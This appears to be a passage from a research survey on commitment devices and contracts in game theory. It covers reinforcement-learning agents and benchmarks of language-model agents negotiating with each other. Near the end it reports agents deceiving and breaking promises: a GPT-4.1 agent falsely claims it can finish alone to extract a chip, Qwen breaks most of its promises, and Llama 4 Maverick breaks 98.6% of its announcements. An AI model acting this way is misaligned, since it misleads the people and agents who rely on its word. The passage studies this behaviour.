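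In the contribution game, each player can guarantee 0 by withholding, so commitments of this kind can give the row player at most about 3.33. This happens when the column player always contributes and the row player contributes a third of the time. The column player then averages (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, and the row player averages (2 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.33. A payment contract can give the row player 4, because both players contribute and the column player pays the row player 2. Without payments, the players can favour one of them only by sometimes choosing an outcome with a lower total payoff, which reduces the average total from 4 to 3.33.

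### Reacting to actions and delegating to a mediator

Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a simpler kind of program, a rule that responds only to the other players' actions, not their code. With two players and two actions each, a player has only four such rules, compared with infinitely many programs. Each player submits a rule and a deposit, and a smart contract looks for a set of actions consistent with every rule.

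If both players in the contribution game submit the rule "match the other player", the rules are consistent with both contributing and with both withholding. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that when all players prefer the same consistent outcome, that outcome occurs, so both contribute. A player who instead commits to withholding causes the other to withhold too, and gets 0. The matching rule is also safe, because it never makes a player contribute alone.

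The assumption about preferred outcomes matters because in some games the players disagree about which consistent outcome is best, and matching is then not an equilibrium. Other sets of rules have no consistent outcome.

Such rules can also stop people from benefiting by staying out of an agreement. In the three-player public-good game, an outsider got 4 because the other two still had reason to contribute. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest that each player match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If one player never contributes, the average for each of the other two is at most one half, which rounds down to zero. Nobody contributes, and the player who tried to free-ride gets 0 instead of 3. The other two would then prefer to go ahead without that player, but they have already committed not to.

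A mediator is an outsider who can act for the players. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2009. As Tewolde and colleagues describe it, each player can choose their own action or delegate the choice to the mediator. The mediator sees who has delegated and follows a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the contribution game, the mediator could contribute for both players if both delegate, and withhold for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than withholding, and is better if the other player delegates.

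Tewolde and colleagues' result about contracts also holds for mediators, which can support any action profile that gives every player a higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the base game.

| Means of commitment | What others must be able to see | Most that one player can get in the contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed payment contract** | What the players did | 4 |
| **Programs that read code** | The code each player will run | 3.33 |
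| **Rules that react to actions** | The rules and the actions they produce | 2 |
| **Mediator** | The mediator's plan and who delegated | 3.33 |

The two figures of 3.33 assume that the programs and the mediator can randomize. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's rules cannot, so the most either player can get is 2.

None of these methods guarantees cooperation. Two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, as are two players who ignore the mediator or commit to withholding. Simultaneous signing has the same problem, but signing one after the other removes it.

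### Combining actions and payments

Players can also commit to both an action and a payment. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who does this before the others move. The next table gives the paper's example, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays middle | Follower plays right |
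|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without a commitment, the leader plays bottom and gets 0, while the follower plays middle and gets 2. The leader can instead commit to playing top a third of the time and paying the follower 1 if the outcome is bottom-left. Each column then gives the follower 2/3 on average. If the follower chooses left, the leader gets 1/3 on average. The leader could make left strictly better for the follower by paying slightly more.

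The leader needs both parts of the commitment to get more than 0. Without a payment, left is never better than right for the follower. If the leader always played bottom, the leader would have to pay 2 to make left as good as middle for the follower, and would be left with 0.

The commitment benefits the leader but reduces the total payoff from 2 to 1. If the leader needed the follower's signature, the follower would refuse any payoff below 2, and the leader would gain nothing.

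Joint commitments avoid this, but the players still have to agree on what to do. That is difficult if each expects to do well without an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

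Player 2 never concedes, because swerving is always better. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, for a total of 10. The largest total available is 8, so no agreement on a single outcome will satisfy both.

The players can instead agree to play a substitute game, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The two papers determine what they will do in the real game and who will pay whom.

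| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 1 dares, player 2 swerves, and player 1 pays 3 units to player 2. The payment changes their payoffs from 8 and 0 to 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they randomize, both daring with probability 5/12 and both swerving otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

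Every payoff in the new table equals half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume they will make it the same way. Whatever the players would have done in the original game, neither ends up worse off and at least one does better. The researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement. The players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game, or even reveal what they expect.

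The method reduces the harm from a failure but doesn't prevent it, since both players may still write "dare" and get −2 instead of −9. It also assumes that people will treat the two games alike, which may not hold if, for instance, the smaller loss makes them bolder. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments between the players makes such improvements substantially more frequent and larger than under earlier methods.

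## Contracts among reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Programmers decide how to calculate the reward, so they can enforce a contract between two agents without a deposit or a court, by subtracting reward from one agent and adding it to the other.

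### A polluted river

Researchers usually model a group of learning agents with a Markov game, which is a game that unfolds over many steps. At each step the game is in some state, such as the position of every agent and object on a map. All the agents choose actions, and the state and actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Agent $i$ looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

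$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In Cleanup, a widely used test game, agents live near an orchard and a river. Pollution builds up in the river, and apples grow only if someone cleans it. Agents earn reward for eating apples but not for cleaning, and while one agent cleans, the others can eat the apples. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games for testing learning agents, describes these games as sequential social dilemmas. In them, cooperation and defection are whole patterns of behaviour, and researchers compare the average reward of each pattern as the number of cooperating co-players changes.

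In a much smaller version of the game, two agents each choose at every step to clean the river or pick apples. A clean river provides 6 apples, which go to whoever is picking, and a dirty river provides none. The river is clean at the next step only if somebody cleans now. The river starts clean, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If each agent decides only by looking at the river, both pick apples when it is clean and one of them cleans when it is dirty. Each agent then eats 3 apples every second step, which is worth about 15.8 to it. An agent that cleaned a clean river would give up 3 apples now to bring the next harvest forward by one step, and end up with about 14.2. But if one agent always cleaned and the other always picked, they would harvest 6 apples every step, worth 60 in total instead of 31.6.

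Agents that train separately on their own rewards tend to reach the worse outcome. Each treats the other as part of its environment and repeats whatever has earned it the most reward, but cleaning a river that is already clean mostly benefits the other agent.

### Putting the transfer into the reward

Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a three-step method for adding a contract stage to such games in their 2023 conference paper, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues published the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in 2024.

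1. One agent proposes a contract $\theta$, which gives a transfer for every combination of state and actions.
2. The other agents vote on it at the same time. The contract takes effect only if all of them accept.
3. The agents play the Markov game. If they have a contract, agent $i$ learns from an altered reward at every step. Otherwise the original rewards apply.

The altered reward is

$$r_i^{\theta}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i(s,a) = 0$$

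The second condition means that the contract only moves reward between agents.

In the river game, a contract could require each agent to pay 3 to the other whenever the other cleans a river that is already clean. If one agent cleans and the other picks 6 apples, each gets 3 per step. The cleaner would also get 3 by picking, but the river would then be dirty at the next step, so cleaning is better. The picker would get nothing by joining the cleaner, because the two payments would cancel. Each agent's total rises from 15.8 to 30.

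An agent cannot break a contract of this kind, because the transfer is part of the reward it learns from and it never has a chance to refuse to pay. It also cannot run out of money, since a reward can fall below zero. If the agents later act for different owners, however, somebody has to move real money between those owners, and the enforcement problems in the previous section return.

Transferable utility also holds by construction, because reward is just a number. The designer, however, chooses the scale of each agent's reward. If the designer counted every apple the first agent eats as 10 instead of 1, that agent would behave the same as before in a game without contracts. But the "efficient" outcome would change, because total reward would be largest when the first agent ate all the apples and the second always cleaned.

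### Why the proposer would choose an efficient contract

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total reward if the agents can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough. Their proof extends the reasoning about a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to games with many steps.

First, the contract makes a plan with the largest total reward stable by penalising departures, as in a single-move game. With many steps, however, an agent might accept the penalty now to reach a state where others will pay it. A large enough penalty rules this out. An agent that always follows the plan never pays anything, so each agent can guarantee itself at least the lowest reward at every step. The transfers add up to zero, so no agent's future can be worth more than the largest possible total minus what the others can guarantee themselves.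 If $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward that an agent can get in one step, a penalty above

$$\frac{n\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

is therefore more than any of the $n$ agents could gain by departing. In the river game this comes to 2 × 6 / 0.1 = 120. A much smaller payment was enough there.

Next, the proposer adds transfers that leave every other agent with only what it would get by refusing. In the river game, for example, the proposer could offer to do all the cleaning in return for about 4.4 apples per step. The other agent would keep about 1.6 per step, or 15.8 in total, and the proposer would get about 44.2 in total. Any waste would reduce the proposer's share, so no equilibrium should contain a wasteful contract.

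### Can the agents still reject everything?

Haupt and colleagues repeat the claim that all subgame-perfect equilibria are efficient. But if two or more agents vote at the same time, the model does not rule out that they all reject the contract, for the same reason as in the three-player vote on a signed contract. They then play the original game, with its inefficient outcome.

The word "all" in the theorem thus needs an extra assumption when there are three or more agents, such as voting in sequence.

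A second gap can arise even with two agents, if their behaviour depends on which offer one of them refused. In the lopsided game of Chicken, the largest total payoff is 3. One equilibrium gives the row player 2 and the column player 0, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Suppose both players expect the first equilibrium if the row player proposes nothing, and the second if the column player rejects a proposal. The column player then accepts only contracts that give it at least 2, which would leave the row player with at most 1. The row player therefore proposes nothing and gets 2, so the total is 2 instead of 3. This cannot happen if the agents' policies depend only on the current state, because the game is in the same state after any refusal. Such policies are common in reinforcement learning, but an agent with memory can behave differently.

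### Which deviations a contract can detect

The penalty in the proof works only if deviations are detectable, meaning that the information the contract depends on shows whether an agent departed from the efficient plan and which agent it was. This is always true of a contract that depends on the full state and everyone's actions. An outsider cannot verify random choices after the fact, but the plan does not need them, because a fully observable Markov game always has an efficient plan without randomisation.

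Sometimes a contract can work with much less information. Suppose payments in the river game can depend only on whether the river is clean, not on what each agent does. The other agent pays the proposer 4 at every step when the river is clean. If the proposer always cleans, it gets 40 and the other agent gets 20. If the proposer picks apples for one step instead, it gains 3 immediately but loses the next step's payment, and its total falls to about 39.4. The state of the river is enough evidence because only one agent has to clean. If keeping the river clean took both agents' work, a dirty river would not show who had stayed away, and any transfer between them would reward one of them, as in Holmstrom's teams.

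The condition is harder to meet when agents observe only part of the state. An agent at the river might stop cleaning because the water is clear or in order to collect apples, and a contract based only on its movements cannot distinguish the two cases. Haupt and colleagues offer a weaker result for such settings: richer sets of possible contracts lead to higher total reward.

Even this depends on what payments the proposer may add. If the plain 2.5 contract is the only one available in the contribution game, each player gets 2. If there is also a contract in which the row player withholds and pays the column player 1.1 for contributing, the row player prefers it because it brings them 2.9. The column player would still sign for a payoff of 0.1, so the total falls from 4 to 3. The row player would have no reason to choose this contract if they could charge the column player a fee for signing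 the efficient 2.5 contract.

### Learning what a contract is worth

The theorem assumes that agents already know how everyone will behave under every contract. Learning agents have to find this out, and they start by behaving almost at random.

Suppose the agents in the river game have learned to pick apples whenever the river is clean, and one proposes the payment of 3 for cleaning. If they accept and keep picking, nobody receives the payment and both earn what they did before, so accepting looks no better than refusing. They would discover the benefit only by playing under the contract long enough for one of them to start cleaning, but an agent that sees no benefit has no reason to keep accepting.

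More voters make this worse. Suppose each voter is still experimenting and accepts a useful contract 10% of the time. With four agents, one proposes and three vote, so a particular voter's acceptance matters only when the other two also accept, which happens once in 100 votes. With eight agents, the other six voters must all accept, which happens once in a million votes.

Christoffersen and colleagues developed a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) to deal with the problem. It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act for many different weightings of its goals. Each contract likewise gives the agents a different reward to maximise.

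MOCA trains agents to play the game before training them to negotiate. The agents practise under contracts drawn from the whole available range, including contracts they would have rejected. Each agent's policy takes the contract as an input, so it can learn to behave differently under different terms. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

For the river game, the first stage would teach the agents something like this:

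| Payment for cleaning a clean river | What the agents do while it is clean | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Both pick | 31.6 |
| **1** | Both pick | 31.6 |
| **3** | One cleans and one picks | 60 |
| **7** | Both clean | 0 |

A payment of 1 is too small to make anyone give up 3 apples. With a payment of 7, the picker would pay out more than the harvest is worth, so both agents clean and neither eats. Agents that had tried only these two payments might conclude that contracts are useless. The practice stage makes them try a payment of 3 as well, and the negotiation stage lets them choose it.

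### The experiments

The tests cover single-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and three multi-step games. The first is Cleanup. In the second, agents share an orchard in which apples grow back more slowly where few are left, so picking the last ones hurts everybody. In the third, cars reach a merge ahead of an ambulance, and each moment of delay does far more harm to the ambulance than to the cars.

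The contracts are much simpler than those in the theorem. In Cleanup, an agent receives a payment for each piece of pollution it removes, and the others share the cost. In the orchard, an agent pays the others for taking an apple from a sparse patch. The agents negotiate only the size of the payment, which keeps the range of contracts small enough to explore.

Christoffersen and colleagues ran groups of two, four and eight agents and compared MOCA with four alternatives:

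- **Separate training:** each agent maximises its own reward with no contract, which shows how costly the dilemma is.
- **Joint training:** the agents learn together to maximise the total reward. This removes the conflict of interest but can make the learning problem very large. A single controller choosing for eight agents with eight actions each would have about 16.8 million combinations to consider at every step.
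- **Gifting:** agents can hand one another reward during play, without having promised anything.
- **Plain contracting:** agents can sign the same contracts but learn to negotiate and play at the same time. Comparing this with MOCA shows whether the separate practice stage helps.

In his 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen reports that contracting raised total reward in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in more complex ones such as the pollution game. These results support the idea that agents can learn to use a suitable contract when someone provides it. They are weaker evidence that agents could solve an unfamiliar dilemma on their own, because the researchers had already worked out which behaviour the contract should reward. Eight agents is also a small group for problems like traffic, and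 he leaves larger groups to future work.

### Gifts, learned incentives and contracts over actions

Gifting is one of the earlier ways to let learning agents pay each other. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced it in 2020 by giving agents an extra action that rewards another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) tests two versions. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses as much reward as the recipient gains. In the budget version, each agent has a fixed amount to give away in each episode (one complete run of the game), and gifts reduce this budget but not the giver's own reward.

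Selfish agents have difficulty learning to give zero-sum gifts. In the river game, the picker might reward the other agent for cleaning, but it loses reward immediately and benefits only if the cleaner changes its behavior over many later episodes. An ordinary learning rule responds to the immediate loss, so the picker is likely to stop giving before the cleaner has learned anything. A contract avoids this because the cleaner knows about the payment in advance and the picker cannot withdraw it. If gifts come from a separate budget, the giver loses no reward, but the designer has to supply the extra reward, and a selfish agent has no particular reason to give it to the agent that did the useful work.

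Jiachen Yang and colleagues addressed the timing problem in 2020. In their method, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes it, an agent chooses transfers by estimating how a reward would change the recipient's next learning update, and how the recipient's new behaviour would affect the agent's own reward. The picker could then learn that paying for cleaning increases its own reward in the long run. However, the picker needs to know fairly accurately how the other agent learns. The incentives are also not binding, so the picker can stop paying at any time.

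Learning agents can also sign contracts that specify actions instead of payments. One design from the same period is for zero-sum games with several players. In these games, two players would do better by joining forces, but each is tempted to let the other do the work. An agent names a partner, the action it wants from the partner and the action it offers in return. If the partner makes the matching proposal, both must carry out those actions. Without such contracts, separate learners failed to form alliances. Because the games are zero-sum, the signatories gain only at the other players' expense, and the contract does not raise the group's total payoff.

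### Work since 2024

A full contract has to list a payment for every combination of actions in every state, so some researchers have looked for simpler transfers. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measures the smallest share of their rewards that agents must exchange to remove the dilemma. In the contribution game, suppose each player keeps a fraction $s$ of their own payoff and gives the rest to the other. When the other player contributes, contributing still brings 2, while withholding brings $4s - (1-s) = 5s - 1$. Contributing is therefore better if $s$ is below 0.6, and the same is true when the other player withholds. The players therefore have to exchange slightly more than 40% of their payoffs. This exchange needs no list of good and bad actions, but someone still has to get the players to agree to it.

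The right payment can also change during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proposes a way for agents to exchange rewards with each other and notes that most earlier incentive methods are sensitive to the rewards in the game. In the river game, for example, if the harvest doubles from 6 apples to 12, a payment of 3 is no longer enough to get anyone to clean, because the cleaner now gives up 6 apples and needs a payment of about 3.2 per step.

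In a very small experiment in *History Matters* (2026), two agents take turns being active for 20 steps, and the active one can help the other. Both use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn. After 5,000 episodes without money transfers, neither agent helped. With transfers, each helped at all 10 of its active steps, for an environmental return of 990. The turns follow a fixed order whatever the agents do, so, unlike in Cleanup, the agents did not have to learn how their actions would change later states.

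In other work, a principal outside the group writes the contracts. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the principal learns which payments to offer while an agent learns how to respond. The method provably converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium with one agent, and an extended version resolves a sequential social dilemma with several agents while changing their rewards as little as possible. In the river game, a principal could get one agent to clean by paying it slightly more than 1.6 per step, while the other agent keeps the whole harvest. The agents then don't have to agree among themselves, but they need a principal willing to pay.

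That division would leave the cleaner with about 16 and the picker with 60. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, train a principal to take such gaps into account. The principal offers every agent the same linear contract, in which pay rises in proportion to results. In their sequential social dilemma, this approach evened out the agents' earnings without reducing overall performance.

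Searching for a good contract can take a lot of computation, because the agents may have to retrain for every contract the designer tries. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the contracts tested so far and uses it to pick the most informative one to try next. The method treats feasibility as a separate goal from performance. In social dilemma games, it found feasible contracts efficiently and improved coordination and total reward.

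All these methods need someone who can change the agents' rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that can observe only its own reward can sustain cooperation without letting others exploit it. It belongs to a line of research that adapts reciprocal strategies to games with many steps. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, whether cooperation or defection. In the river game, two agents with a memory could take turns cleaning and go back to picking together if either skipped a turn. The one that cleaned first would get about 28.4 and the other about 31.6. Skipping a turn would leave an agent with about 15.8, so both would keep to the arrangement without a contract. But they would have to discover the pattern and the threat by themselves, and turn-taking alone cannot give either agent the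 44.2 that a proposer could get from a contract.

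## Contracts written by language-model agents

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, researchers decided what a contract could cover and the agents negotiated only the size of a payment. Agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the rules of a game in ordinary language, draft the terms themselves, argue about them and decide whether to sign. They need no practice at a game first, so researchers can try the same agent in many games.

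In an early trial, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Julian Yocum and colleagues used the video game Minecraft to test the formal contracts developed for learning agents. According to Wyse and colleagues, the contracts in that work could still change only the agents' rewards. Two benchmarks from 2026 let the agents decide more for themselves.

### Proposing a contract and voting on it

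Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval around four social dilemmas. The first two are a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-good game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. If not, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets that number minus 2. Both would do well by naming 5, but each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

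The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the names of the games and called the actions "A0", "A1" and so on, so that the models could not simply repeat what they had read about famous dilemmas.

The contract stage had three steps before play:

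1. Each agent proposes a contract that gives one whole number for every action. A player who takes an action with a positive number collects that many points from the others in equal shares. A player who takes an action with a negative number pays that many points to them.
2. The agents vote for all the proposals they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign.

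In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Now consider a contract that requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, their payments cancel and each still gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

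Tewolde and colleagues used the vote to narrow the choice to a single contract before anyone signed. Without it, agents choosing among several similar contracts could easily sign different ones, or two players could reach a standoff by each insisting on their own version.

### How contracts compared with other methods

The researchers ran every combination of models three times under each arrangement, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. Besides contracts, they tested repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners who could see each other's record, and mediators that act for players who delegate to them. The agents designed and voted on the mediators too. The table uses a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully.

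| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Changing partners with a record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repeated play** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

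Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public-good game. In the trust game, mediators and repeated play did slightly better than contracts. A mediator in the public-good game needs all three players to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Once everyone has signed a good contract, a player only has to notice which action now has the higher payoff.

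The theory does not predict these differences. The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues about contracts and mediators also applies to repeated play and to a fuller version of the record, if the game is likely enough to continue. It does not rule out the equilibrium in which everybody refuses to sign and defects, but the agents usually avoided it in the experiments. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and once a contract had won, all the players signed it at an even higher rate.

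Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that did better than the rest. Average payoffs rose to about 1.0 with contracts, with mediators and with repeated play, so contracts no longer had an advantage. Without any mechanism, payoffs fell to 0.02.

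This simulation changes how common each model is but not how it behaves. It suggests that the models best at using contracts do not benefit from wrecking them. It cannot rule out that somebody would build an agent to exploit the other signatories, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

The low rate of cooperation without a mechanism may not hold for other models either. Apart from GPT-4o, the six models almost always defected without one. But *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, of twelve models, some never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the others cooperated far more than people do. A contract can raise cooperation less when the agents would have cooperated anyway.

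### Good drafts, weak players and generous ones

The models were fairly good at drafting contracts. In the public-good game 94% of their drafts, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81%, would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. A group needs only one such draft, provided its members recognise it when they vote.

The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time, but the other models' worked only 50% to 67%. A player who receives the full investment gets 20 points by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so a contract has to improve the payoff from sharing, relative to keeping, by at least 10 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 1-point change is enough to remove the temptation to defect.

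GPT-4o earned the least under contracts, with an average of 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which the model worked out that one action was always best but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Contracts may also make a game too complicated for a weaker model. In the stag hunt, joint cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the players only have to trust each other to choose it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B both averaged about 3.5 points there with contracts, compared with 4.4 and 4.9 with repeated play alone.

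In the public-good game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. Under contracts, the models averaged 1.44, but Claude earned 0.85 and Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Claude's results varied widely between runs, so a few very large payments may explain much of its loss.

Claude ended up with less than universal defection would have given it, even though it could have refused every contract. In theory, no player signs a contract that leaves them below their disagreement payoff, but the right to refuse protects an agent only if it can predict how the others will behave once they have all signed. Claude's average rose to 1.15 after simulated selection reduced the share of models that took advantage of Claude.

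### A board game with promises that can be broken

A CoopEval contract only needs a number for every action. In CT-Bench, the board game by Wyse and colleagues, the agents must first work out which promises they need.

Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, one of which the player uses to enter the goal. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't earns nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves ten chips, so a player who takes it without help finishes with 70 points, and the two can earn at most 140 together.

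Each player can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards. Another 20 are mutually dependent, so each player needs exactly two chips from the other. The remaining 40 are asymmetric: the red player can finish alone, but the blue player cannot.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for each other's future moves, but they can refuse to pay when the move comes. This brings back the hold-up problem, because a player who has already crossed the squares where it needed help has little reason left to keep its promise.

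Before anyone moves, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues compare three types. Two are the agreements about squares described earlier. A program with a list enforces one, and a second language model, the judge, enforces the other. In the third, each player promises the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, and each played against a copy of itself:

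| | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.77 | 60% |
| **Squares, enforced by a program** | 0.89 | 79% |
| **Squares, interpreted by a judge** | 0.75 | 57% |
| **Sharing points** | 0.78 | 62% |

Only contracts enforced by a program helped much overall. They helped less when players could swap chips on the spot instead of making promises, with a joint reward of 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with one. This fits the idea that a contract is most useful when one side has to deliver before the other.

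The effect of enforcement is clearer when different models are paired. GPT-4.1 played the much smaller Qwen-3-30B on mutually dependent boards. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of its 102. Qwen averaged about 52 points and GPT-4.1 about 3. With a program enforcing the list of squares, Qwen averaged 65 and GPT-4.1 averaged 49. Under a contract that shared points, GPT-4.1 still averaged only about 4. That contract rewarded Qwen if its partner finished but did not require it to give up anything for its partner's moves.

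### Why ordinary language did worse than code

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a program, and 46% with an ordinary-language agreement and a judge.

The agreements covered about 2.6 squares per game under both methods, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needs two chips from the other, so in a typical game the agents still had to make more promises during play. Agents whose contract was a list proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4, while agents relying on the judge proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

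Wyse and colleagues found that when agents declined to trade, those with a judge cited their existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for those with a list. The researchers conclude that the ordinary-language agreement made the agents too confident that they had already arranged what they needed.

The judge's mistakes do not seem to explain the result. Of 1,155 moves it approved under a contract, only 3 were outside the agreement, but that check would not reveal moves the judge wrongly refused to cover. The two methods also differ in more than the language of the contract. Agents using a program had to confirm a finished list, which gave them another chance to notice a missing square, while agents using the judge had only the conversation. A test in which both groups confirmed a plain-English summary would show how much of the gap comes from that extra step.

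Such gaps arose in a negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1. One agent mistakenly offered a red chip for a blue square, and the other corrected it. The next draft left out a red square that the second agent had to cross, and the second agent caught that too. The second agent also claimed that it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, which was impossible on that board. The first agent believed this and agreed to provide an extra green chip.

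### Who gained when one player was stronger

On asymmetric boards, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker player's average score by 68%. The stronger player's score did not change significantly.

To see what the stronger player missed, suppose it can finish alone with 70 points and the weaker player needs one red chip to finish. Without a deal, they get 70 and 0. With the chip, both can finish and earn 140 in total, a gain of 70. Nash's bargaining solution would split that gain equally, leaving the stronger player with 105 and the weaker one with 35.

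But if each player agrees to pay for one of the other's squares and both take six moves, both finish with 70 and the stronger player gains nothing. Wyse and colleagues found that 49% of these contracts on asymmetric boards gave each player the same number of squares. They suggest that the agents defaulted to balanced terms because a better deal would have required planning a new route and a contract at the same time.

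Contracts for sharing points looked much less equal. The contract gave points to only one player on 39% of asymmetric boards, and on 74% for the two Qwen models. In one negotiation, the stronger player first demanded 20 points, the weaker player offered 5, and they settled on 18, with the weaker player getting nothing in return.

Even under that contract, the weaker player in the example above gets most of the gain. Giving up the red chip leaves the stronger player with 65 points and the weaker player with 75. After the payment of 18, they have 83 and 57. The 20-point limit prevented the stronger player from asking for half of the gain.

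Other results fit bargaining theory better. The stronger player came out of the negotiation 12.9 points ahead on average when GPT-4.1 could see the other side's position, chips and best route, and 5.1 points ahead when neither side could. On boards where neither player was stronger, the player who spoke first secured about 60% of the promised points, although either could reject an offer and make another.

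All these figures come from two players on a small board. The prompts told the agents to be selfish and gave them the best routes, so the game tested bargaining more than planning. Nobody tried to mislead or bribe the judge. Most results rest on a single run per board. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times, the order of the contract types stayed the same, but with a judge, the share of games that both players finished varied by 10 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in both benchmarks, and they may be better at interpreting or exploiting an ambiguous agreement.

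### Agreements that nobody enforces

CoopEval and CT-Bench enforce signed terms automatically, and the agents play for points. Other experiments remove this enforcement and show how much difference it makes.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and then acted. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about visiting a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the players go. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games.

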